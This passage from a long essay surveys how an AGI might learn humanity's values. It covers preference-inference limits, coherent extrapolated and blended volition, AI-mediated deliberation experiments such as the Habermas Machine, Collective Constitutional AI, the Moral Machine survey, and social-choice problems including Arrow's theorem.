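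Receiving help may have made people more generous, or it may have shown some of them what the counter was for. The tutorials had checked only that players could move around, cook and deliver soup, so some players may have wanted to help all along without knowing how. An agent trained on the first round would infer the same low weight in either case.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. She makes the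 same call in both cases, although in the second she wants the opposite outcome and has probably misjudged the odds.

In practice, we could watch Alice in other games, including one where she knew Bob's cards. But interpreting those games also takes assumptions about how she thinks, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that watching alone can never determine what a person values. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's values into actions, including the person's biases. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner connects the two, so even a learner that knew exactly what a person would do in every situation couldn't rule out any set of values from behaviour alone. The proof doesn't depend on how capable the learner is, so it applies to an AGI too.

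Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the facts equally well, doesn't work here because some of the simplest are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do, and so never make a mistake. For every sensible explanation, there is also one about as simple in which the person has the opposite values and always acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to describe many specific human biases.

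### Assumptions that help

The learner therefore has to start with some assumptions about what people value or how they make mistakes. The most common assumption, also used in the points game, is that people usually choose what is better by their own values and make mistakes at random. This works badly when people keep making the same mistake. Someone who repeatedly lends money to a brother who never repays it may be generous, or may mistakenly expect repayment each time. A learner that assumed mistakes were random would treat each loan as further evidence of generosity.

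Some researchers have built particular weaknesses, such as impatience, into their models of people, and then inferred both what a person prefers and how impatient they are. This helps only with the weaknesses the researchers thought to include. Another option is to study how people go wrong when their goal is known, and assume that they go wrong in similar ways elsewhere. In the cooking game, a round that paid players to share would have shown which of them knew how to share.

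People's judgements of one another could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions, and a system could learn some of them from how people react to one another. An apology suggests that an act was a mistake, and thanks suggest that help was welcome, which a record of choices alone would not show. The system would still have to assume that most apologies are sincere, and people from different cultures may explain the same behaviour differently.

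A language model may have learned many of these assumptions from text. Leibo and colleagues recall that safety researchers asked in 2016 how to get a cleaning robot to throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. Researchers expected this kind of common sense to be hard to specify, but today's language models can already identify which of the two somebody is likely to want back. So the ambiguity is probably less serious in practice than the proof suggests, at least where nearly everyone agrees. Where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, the model has only their conflicting opinions to learn from.

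Leibo and colleagues also doubt that a society has a shared set of values to discover. They think societies hold together by having ways to settle conflicts between people who want different things. They model a person's decisions as pattern completion, in which the person does what seems likely to come next in that situation, much as a language model continues a text. If they are right, a system could learn to behave acceptably by picking up local patterns of approval and disapproval, without working out anyone's underlying values, and could adjust as the patterns changed. But it would learn a cruel norm in the same way as a kind one. To tell them apart, it would need to hear from people who object to the norm and learn their reasons, which it often can't do just by watching.

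## Can people reason together towards principles for it to learn?

A group that enforces a cruel norm may never hear a good argument against it. In that case, a system that learns only by watching the group won't encounter one either. Deliberation could bring out such arguments. People would discuss what they want from the system, answer one another's objections, and give the system the principles they arrive at.

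An opinion poll would be much cheaper, but many people asked how an AGI should treat the dying will be considering the question for the first time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that poll answers can depend on the wording of the question, and that a poll gives people no chance to discuss other points of view. Online discussion isn't clearly better, because people there tend to seek out those who agree with them. Goertzel and Pitt also complain that people's online posts are often very brief. When they were writing, Twitter limited posts to 140 characters, and arguments there often ended with one or both sides admitting that they couldn't explain their views in so little space.

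### Working through a disagreement

Goertzel and Pitt want people who wouldn't normally associate to have long exchanges about difficult subjects, including how people feel about them. They take their method from Adam Kahane's 2004 book *Solving Tough Problems*, in which people on opposite sides of a conflict imagine several possible futures together in great detail. This builds sympathy between them, and discussing concrete situations helps them get past their slogans. They may also come up with ideas that nobody on either side would have had alone.

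The result should be a blend of their views. For example, the patient's relatives disagree about whether the doctor should tell her the diagnosis. If they talked through how her next few months might go, including what she might guess and what she might want to do while she still could, they might agree that the doctor should first ask her how much she wants to know, so that nobody lies to her or forces the news on her. By Goertzel and Pitt's test, this is a good blend if each side agrees that it keeps enough of the essence of its own view. A brother who thinks that even the question would terrify her could still refuse to agree.

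Goertzel and Pitt's main evidence is that the method helped South Africa end apartheid peacefully. That is a single case, with much else going on, and both sides had strong reasons to want a settlement. People discussing the values of a future AGI would have less reason to compromise. Goertzel and Pitt also point out that well-moderated mailing lists sometimes get opponents to discuss their views productively. Even if the opponents still disagree afterwards, they may find out exactly where their values differ, which would be useful information for an AGI.

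### Blended or extrapolated?

Goertzel and Pitt call their goal coherent blended volition (CBV), in contrast to an earlier proposal in which a machine does the reflecting. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggests that an AGI should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...". According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the essay obsolete almost immediately, but Goertzel and Pitt were answering that version.

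In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

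The system would extrapolate everyone in this way, including how they would influence one another, and act where the results agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky would also require much more agreement for the system to bring about something specific than to prevent something. If people's volitions proved too unpredictable or contradictory, a young system should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

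Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone could program a clearly right way to extrapolate people's wishes, because choosing between the many possible versions would take subtle human judgement. They also see no strong reason to expect the extrapolated wishes to converge, or the result to reflect needs that any human could recognise. They would rather have people do the reflecting, using better Internet tools. A long discussion includes some of the same steps as extrapolation, since participants learn facts, hear new arguments and notice what they would be ashamed to defend, and they can object at every step. Nobody can check an extrapolation that goes beyond what people today can understand, which is why Yudkowsky gives such distant results less power to initiate actions than to block them.

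Yudkowsky's proposal needs agreement only on some matters, which weakens the objection about convergence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example of people who would all agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but not on the best pizza toppings. The system should then protect them from the machine but not intervene over toppings. In one respect CBV needs more agreement, because actual people have to accept the blend while they still have their present loyalties and grudges. What they accept will also depend on who took part, what they knew and how tired they were.

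The two approaches also discard wishes for different reasons. Goertzel and Pitt imagine a man, Bob, who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Extrapolation would drop the wish because it conflicts with Bob's own aspiration. Goertzel's earlier version of CBV would drop it because it is presumably uncommon and doesn't fit with humanity's other values. That test works for Bob's wish, but it could also discard the views of the first people to object to an accepted cruelty, which are also uncommon and fit badly with everyone else's. The later version protects such people better if they are invited to take part, because each party must agree that the blend includes the essentials of its view.

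Requiring consent is also dangerous, because it gives power to anyone who can make failure to agree terrible for the others. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with a version of this problem. Suppose representatives of everybody's volitions have to reach an agreement, and if they fail, one person chosen at random decides the whole future. 99 per cent of people would create a future worth 1 to everyone, while 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For an ordinary person, failure is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 on average. Ordinary people would therefore do better to give the 1 per cent everything they asked for short of the hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this rules out a random dictator as the fallback. People negotiating a blend would need a tolerable fallback too.

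Arbital describes extrapolated volition as far too complicated for a first attempt at AGI, and suitable only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a system with a complicated goal. Goertzel and Pitt wanted guidance for the first powerful AGIs, and thought that tools for deep discussion would be much easier to build than software that could extrapolate volition. People could therefore negotiate the goals of early systems and leave extrapolation for later, if at all.

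### Ethics as negotiation

Goertzel and Pitt prefer human discussion mainly because it is practical. Cox (2015) goes further in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, arguing that ethics itself should be a dialogue, for people and AGIs alike. He objects to theories in which a judge works out the right answer alone from a principle, such as producing the greatest happiness. In a negotiation, no party can settle the outcome beforehand, and the parties often change what they are negotiating about.

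He illustrates this with a class taught by the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel. A doctor has four patients who will die without a new organ, and a fifth who is healthy. Sandel asked whether the doctor should kill the healthy patient to save the rest. One student suggested taking organs from one of the four, who would have died anyway, to save the other three. Sandel replied that this was interesting but spoiled the point of his example. Cox thinks teachers should encourage this kind of thinking, because it removes the dilemma. But the student's answer is less satisfying by Cox's own standard, because nobody in the story asks the patient who would be sacrificed.

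Cox wants to replace the Golden Rule with what he calls the Rainbow Rule, which is to treat others as they would have us treat them. The Golden Rule works well among people who want similar things, but when very different people follow it, they can end up imposing their own tastes on each other. The Rainbow Rule usually requires asking others what they want, because we are bad at imagining it. Cox also redefines objectivity as impartiality, so a decision becomes more objective as it takes into account more of the people and interests involved. He expects an AGI brought up this way to see people as worth talking to, and to look for solutions that benefit both itself and them.

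Cox concedes that negotiators can all agree on something that abuses people who aren't there, and that people's wishes conflict even when a family plans a picnic. He also cites the Athenians, who told the weakly defended people of Melos that the strong take what they can. This imbalance of power is the most serious problem for an AGI, because a much stronger party negotiates only if it wants to. Talking with people might make an AGI want to negotiate more, but Cox has no experiment showing this.

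### A machine that drafts common ground

Deliberation among many people is hard to organise. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between including as many people as possible, giving them an equal say, and having them think carefully. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Landemore considers the French Great National Debate of 2019, which tried to involve millions of citizens with little technology, and asks whether AI might do better.

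Goertzel and Pitt suggested that an AGI could moderate discussions between opposing groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested something similar with language models in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

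About five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The machine repeats this several times, and the participants rank the resulting statements themselves. They then write criticisms of the top statement, and the machine uses these to draft revised statements for another vote. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

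The voting rule, called the Schulze method, picks the option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. Unlike a Borda count, it would therefore choose the advice to tell the sister about her husband. Because it uses only rankings, nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but it also can't give extra weight to people who really do feel strongly, as Yudkowsky wanted to.

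To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they received training and could earn a generous bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, and they still agreed with its statements more after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine also took seconds to write a statement, while the mediators took minutes.

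Whether the discussion changed anything matters more for teaching an AGI. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so in another experiment everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine received them for only some of the statements. People gave higher rankings to the statements that used their criticisms, so their objections had improved the text, at least in their own judgment.

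Their views changed as well. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority raises agreement by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five discussions. Among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not rise. This supports Goertzel and Pitt's view that people need more than exposure to other opinions. In an exploratory analysis, views moved similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI in particular.

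People moved towards the majority more often than away from it. This is less worrying because the machine's statements also reflected minority views, at least on the researchers' measure of where a text falls between the two sides. Minorities made up 29 per cent of participants on average, and their views had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of the questions, the views of groups that had deliberated separately tended to move in the same direction.

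| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence of a shift in views is strongest for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. The shifts didn't seem to be caused by a slant in the machine's statements.

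This is encouraging, because separate groups should often move the same way if discussion brings out good reasons. But they might also move together because they all lacked the same facts. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also notes that it doesn't inform its participants. The researchers also vetted the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, so the most bitter moral disputes may be missing. They measured views immediately before and after the discussions, so the results can't show whether the changes lasted.

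Better conversation doesn't always change minds. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested messages, which the person could use, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy they were discussing. This tolerance may be enough for people who have to live together, but it wouldn't produce a shared principle.

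The people who used the Habermas Machine never spoke to one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this removes nonverbal cues and the chance to form relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human side of deliberation. Goertzel and Pitt's idea relies on the emotional bonds that people form by working through scenarios together, so experiments with the machine test only part of it.

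Some critics question whether deliberation should aim for consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought it should be designed to produce consensus. A machine that searches for a statement everyone will endorse may also find one too vague to be useful. Nearly everyone would endorse "be honest and kind", but that wouldn't help the doctor decide what to tell his patient. Tessler and colleagues measured whether people agreed with a statement, but a principle for an AGI also has to settle cases. One test would be to give the principle to people from both sides and see whether they reach the same verdict on cases they hadn't discussed.

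### Sending a representative

The experiments used groups of about five people. Tessler and colleagues think that newer models could handle a thousand opinions at once, but people would still have to read the drafts and write their criticisms. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies the participants' time as the remaining bottleneck, since an AI mediator saves only the mediator's time, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

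Goertzel and Pitt had a similar idea in 2012. They expected few people to have time for the details of public policy, so an AGI might make decisions based on profiles of people's beliefs and involve the people themselves on contentious issues. The representatives would have to recognise which issues were contentious.

Representatives would make blended volition more like extrapolated volition. When a representative changes its position in response to a new argument, it is predicting what its owner would think after hearing that argument. The prediction could easily be wrong. In the month-long study by Yun and colleagues, a model that had talked with people still underestimated how much they cared about tradition. If thousands of representatives made the same mistake, they could agree on something that many of their owners would reject. The owners would need to see the result and the arguments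 behind it, and be able to refuse it, which would again take some of their time.

### From agreement to behaviour

Public deliberation has changed the rules of an automated system at least once. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe how the United States revised its system for allocating donated kidneys. The old system counted time on the waiting list and the years of life a recipient could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to elderly people and whether it took account of medical urgency. The revision took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. It produced a formula that weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it.

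A computer could apply the kidney formula exactly once everyone had agreed on it, but a language model trained on a written principle may follow it in some conversations and not in others. In Constitutional AI, the best-known way of training a model on such principles, the model learns by checking its own answers against a list called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate a constitution much more easily than the separate choices of many paid raters.

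In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project involving the AI company Anthropic, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues let members of the public help write a constitution for an AI. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers gathered guidelines for how an AI should behave and used a voting system to select among them. They then grouped and rewrote the chosen guidelines by hand, and trained a model on the result.

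Participants didn't have to answer one another's objections in these steps, so the process was more like a poll in which people can suggest questions than like Goertzel and Pitt's long exchanges. It can show what people already agree on, but it does little to help them reach a new position. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also warns that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants choose govern everyone.

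Rewriting the public's statements as a constitution gave the researchers considerable power. Four of them did the rewriting, and members of the same team trained and tested the model. Some editing was unavoidable because people don't usually write in a form suited to training. But an editor who merges several statements can easily lose a condition that somebody cared about. For instance, if one participant wrote that an AI should ask about a family's religion before advising on a funeral, a general principle about respecting beliefs would leave out the instruction to ask.

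The model trained on the public's constitution performed as well as the one trained on Anthropic's, or better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes this as a hopeful sign for democratic alignment, and it suggests that consulting the public need not make a model worse. It is much weaker evidence that the model did what the public had asked. *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. It also cites Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles about doing good for humanity are enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific ones help to steer the details. Two constitutions with similar general principles might therefore produce similar scores, even if they disagreed about particular cases. To see whether public input made a difference, researchers would need to test the models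 on those cases.

OpenAI took a different approach in 2023, when its Democratic Inputs programme paid ten teams to design ways for the public to help shape AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and found that they shared several largely unspoken assumptions. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps started outside the technology industry. They also quote a participant who, without arguing for or against abortion, says that someone deciding about a pregnancy should get information and support from a person who won't push them either way. People who disagree about abortion might accept this as a rule for how a chatbot should talk, though those who think abortion is killing may see neutrality as taking a side.

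The programme funded procedures, which affect a model only if a company uses them and trains the model on the results. Neither project shows how much the public has influenced the documents that guide the companies' main models. To trace that influence, outsiders would need to see each document before and after a consultation, along with the proposals the company rejected and its reasons. They would also need tests of whether the model's behaviour changed with the wording. In both projects the company could decide what to do with the results, so the public's role was advisory.

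A later proposal by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, would give the final decision to a Global Governance Council, formed through a democratic process and advised by a Global Ethics Council. The Governance Council could intervene if an AGI clearly threatened public safety or intentionally violated human rights. Nobody has tried this, and governments and companies would have to give up a lot of power for it to work.

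Smitsman and colleagues call their framework a guide for a participatory process, but they have already drafted a vision, a purpose and sixteen commitments. One of their principles is that the universe "embodies an indivisible wholeness". Many religious and secular people would disagree, and they would have to start the discussion by arguing against a text that someone else had written.

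## Whose values would be learned?

The central objection to having humanity teach an AGI is that humanity holds many moral views, and whoever sets up the teaching has to decide which of them the system will learn. Smitsman and colleagues wrote down the commitments they drafted, so anyone who disagrees can point to the sentence they object to. A system that learns from ratings, conversation or observed conduct also ends up with somebody's values, but usually there is no written record of whose values they are.

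Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, breaks the decision about whose values to learn into three parts: standing (whose views count), measurement (how designers identify those views), and aggregation (how the views are combined into one that the system can act on). He argues that designers can't leave these questions to the AI, because it would need some method of answering them and the designers would have chosen that method. Countries that gave women the vote had the same difficulty, since at first only men could vote on whether to do it.

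Many people want to consult the public because it seems unfair for a few programmers to impose their morals on everyone else. Baum finds this sentiment admirable but thinks consulting the public can at most reduce how much the programmers impose.

### How far people disagree

None of this would matter if people everywhere agreed. One of the largest tests of whether they do was the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes would kill. The site varied who was in each group and what they were doing. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

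Worldwide, people most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to save young characters than old ones. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion affected the strength of the preferences but never reversed one. The differences between countries were larger, and the researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters.

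| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Closer to the average on age and social status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for saving the young and people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France | Much stronger preference for saving the young, people of high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

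The same clusters appeared among people who had looked only at the pictures and not the written descriptions, so translation probably didn't produce them. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several: the overall pattern was the same in every country, but its strength varied a good deal.

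This is somewhat encouraging, because a system would rarely find one culture approving of exactly what another condemns. But differences in how strongly cultures hold their values matter whenever two values conflict. Suppose the car must hit either one child or two old people. Two cultures that both prefer to save the young and to save more lives can still make opposite choices, because one cares more about age and the other about numbers.

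*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposes modelling each voter's preferences and having all the models vote whenever a self-driving car faces a dilemma. Critics reply that counting preferences doesn't settle what is right. Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, calls the Moral Machine a market survey of whether the public will accept a dangerous technology. In a critique summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Etienne objects that the respondents were unusually tech-savvy and gave unreasoned first reactions.

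The results support the critics. Respondents tended to save executives over homeless people, and this preference was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. That hardly seems a reason for a car to value a homeless person's life less, or to value it least in the most unequal countries. Awad and colleagues don't claim that it is. They say the public's preferences need not be the main basis for policy, and they mention a German ethics commission that in 2017 ruled out any distinction by age, contrary to one of the strongest preferences in their data. But they think policymakers should know what the public expects, since people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant.

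*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects to the question on the Moral Machine website, which is about what one driver should do, although the answer is then treated as a rule for every car. Such a rule is a public policy, and people discussing policy might prefer to talk about lower speeds or safer crossings, which the website didn't offer. Anyone who collects moral judgements for an AGI will face the same problem, because the people who write the questions decide which solutions the public can consider.

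### Who counts?

A system can learn most easily from its users, but it often affects other people too. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers' choices. The passengers may want to go fast so they arrive sooner, but everyone else would be better off if the car saved energy, because people who will never ride in it share the pollution. One study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed.

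Users are also a small and unusual part of humanity. In 2025, OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, about 6 per cent of the world's population. That number has grown since, but people without Internet access, who are mostly poor, still can't use any chatbot.

Projects that tried to recruit a broad range of people have also struggled to do so. Kirk and colleagues recruited their PRISM raters through a crowdwork site whose workers outside Britain and the United States were mostly in Europe and North America. To correct for this, they set up separate studies for 33 countries and gave each world region a similar quota. All raters had to speak English and be over 18. The Moral Machine was available in ten languages, but not in Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. It also relied on people who happened to find it, and the clusters left out about a hundred of the countries and territories it reached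 because they had too few respondents.

A designer can correct for some of this by giving more weight to people from groups with few respondents, but the weights can become extreme. Among the countries that Awad and colleagues clustered, the smallest sample had 101 people and the largest had 448,125. If every person counts equally, the country with 101 respondents has almost no influence. Giving every country equal weight fixes that, but each of those 101 people then counts about 4,400 times as much as a person from the largest sample, and any oddity in the small sample is treated as the view of the whole country. Weighting also can't add the views of groups that nobody surveyed.

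It is also not obvious that everyone's values should count. Baum asks about serial killers and other people who might train a system to do terrible things. Excluding them seems sensible, but somebody would have to decide who is too antisocial to take part, and ideas about madness and deviance have changed greatly. A designer making that decision a century ago would probably have excluded people we now think were right, or at least harmless.

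Young children can't usefully take part, and about a quarter of humanity is under 15, but their parents will usually speak up for them. People who haven't been born yet have no such advocates, although they may eventually far outnumber us. Studies usually find that people care less about future events than about present ones. A system that learned only from living people might use up resources that later generations will need, even while correctly following its teachers' wishes.

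Animals are in a similar position. Robots already help manage livestock in some places. Baum points out that robots that learn only from humans could continue or worsen the cruelty of factory farming, because the farm's managers would teach them and the farmhands who sometimes felt sorry for the animals would be gone. A robot that gave weight to the animals' interests as well might find kinder methods, though it might also produce less food or conclude that the animals should go free.

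People can act as proxies for all these groups, as trustees already do for children. But someone has to choose the proxies, and the choice matters because a dairy farmer and an animal rights campaigner would give very different accounts of what a cow wants. A proxy for future people also has no way to find out what they want.

Giving each person's values equal weight also gives people a reason to change who is in the population. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that someone who wanted to influence the result could try to change society itself, for instance through fertility policy or even genocide. This would be much easier with software, because if advanced AIs had standing, anyone who could make ten billion copies of one could outvote humanity. Denying AIs standing would avoid the problem, but might be unjust if they had interests that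 mattered.

### How are views measured?

Once designers have decided whose views count, they have to find out what those views are. This is difficult because people don't have one consistent set of values that every method would reveal.

Wording alone can change an answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. Of those told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. Of those told that 400 people would die under it, only 22 per cent did, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. A designer who asks an AGI's teachers about risk could therefore get a majority for either the safe option or the gamble, depending on how the question is worded.

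The method used to measure values can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which used both surveys and observed behaviour. The studies estimated a discount rate, which is how quickly a benefit loses value to someone who has to wait for it. The estimates ranged from −6 per cent a year, meaning people valued later benefits more than earlier ones, to infinity, meaning they gave the future no value at all. The studies covered different things, such as money and health, but Baum thinks much of the variation came from the methods. An AGI planning a dam or a pension system would make very different decisions using rates from opposite ends of that range.

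People also say one thing and do another. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save fuel. Either behavior could be taken to reflect her real values. PRISM shows a similar gap. Participants said beforehand how much they cared about qualities such as creativity or factual accuracy, and after each conversation they said how much those qualities had mattered to their choice of response. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task may explain part of this, so it doesn't prove that people don't know what they value. But a developer would still have to decide which set of answers to train on.

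Even a stable answer may reflect something other than a value. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found that people in Japan had a much stronger preference than people in Britain for cars that protect pedestrians. The difference might come from a stronger sense of social responsibility in Japan, but it might also come from recent news about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians, or from the fact that fewer people there own cars. If the news caused the difference, a survey a few years later might have given a different result.

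Some designers would prefer to measure what people would want after careful reflection, which is the idea behind coherent extrapolated volition. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children. If everyone followed this view, humanity would die out, which few people would want before reflecting. Designers would also have to choose between solitary reflection and group discussion, and groups have faults such as favouring their members over outsiders.

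### How are they combined?

Even if an AGI counts everyone who should count and knows exactly what each of them wants, majority preferences can form a cycle, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose an AGI manages a town's water in a drought and must decide whether homes, farms or the river come first. The town has three equally large groups. One ranks homes first, then farms, then the river. Another ranks them farms, river, homes, and the last ranks them river, homes, farms. Two thirds of the town prefer homes to farms, two thirds prefer farms to the river, and two thirds prefer the river to homes. Whatever the AGI puts first, most people would rather it had put something else first.

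In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking that never goes in circles. We also make two modest demands. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking should place it higher. And the group's order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two, so that adding or removing another option can't reverse it. Arrow showed that the only rule that always meets these demands is a dictatorship, which always copies the same person's ranking.

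Every other rule therefore has at least one fault. Majority voting can produce cycles, and the Borda count lets an option that nobody ranks first affect the winner, as in the case of the woman's sister. The theorem doesn't imply that these failures are common. When opinions differ along a single scale, such as how much water to release from a dam, majority voting usually gives a consistent result. But an AGI would face many questions on which opinions don't fit on a single scale, and somebody would have to choose which fault its voting rule should have.

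Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so one way around it is to measure how much people care. Suppose the town has 1,000 people, and the system must either shut off the water at night or close the swimming pool. Ten residents need running water overnight for their home dialysis machines. The other 990 mildly prefer to keep the pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pool matters 0.02 to each of the 990, while the night supply matters 0.9 to each dialysis patient.

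| Rule | Case for the pool | Case for the night supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 990 | 10 | Pool |
| Add up how much people care | 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | Pool |
| Avoid the largest loss to any one person | 0.02 | 0.9 | Night supply |

Counting how much people care was supposed to protect the patients. It reduces the margin from 99:1 to about 2:1, but they still lose because there are so many swimmers. The patients would win if fewer than 450 people cared about the pool, so whether ten people get their treatment depends on how popular swimming is. The rule in the last row protects them, but it would also protect one person from a loss of 0.9 even if that meant a loss of 0.85 for everybody else.

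Adding these numbers also requires that one person's 0.02 can be compared with another's 0.9. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's values. It suggests giving everyone the same maximum and minimum, so that nobody gains influence by having stronger feelings about everything. The result then depends on which outcomes the scale covers. If it covers only the two options in front of the town, each person's favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the sum gives the same result as a vote, 990 to 10. The pool becomes a minor matter again if the scale covers everything that could happen in a person's life.

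Some people refuse to put a number on certain values. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. A system that took both literally would have to weigh one infinite value against another. It could cap both values, but that would misrepresent what both people believe.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that voting on values or averaging them also loses people's knowledge of where each value applies. People may rank honesty above tact in general but know that a doctor should be careful about when and how to give a patient bad news. The paper proposes recording the situations in which each value applies, and whether one value improves on another. This keeps more of what people know, though somebody still has to judge what counts as an improvement.

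### Principles that different people can accept

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the most developed reply to the objection. He thinks we should look for principles that people with different moralities can all accept, each for their own reasons, instead of the true moral theory to put into AI. John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gabriel argues that even if someone found the true theory, they probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument, and building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on people who disagree.

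Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, some because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and some because rights have a good record of reducing harm. A system that respected human rights would not have to choose between these views. Agreeing on principles also has an advantage over adding up the preferences of whoever is available, because people can agree to protect those who can't take part, such as animals or future generations.

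But people agree more easily on general principles than on what those principles require. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have much wider support than rights to receive things such as health care. In the drought, shutting off the mains could count as harming the patients or as failing to provide for them, so people who accept the same rights could still disagree about what to do. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a factory that pollutes a region but brings it jobs. People for and against the factory can both appeal to the good of the community.

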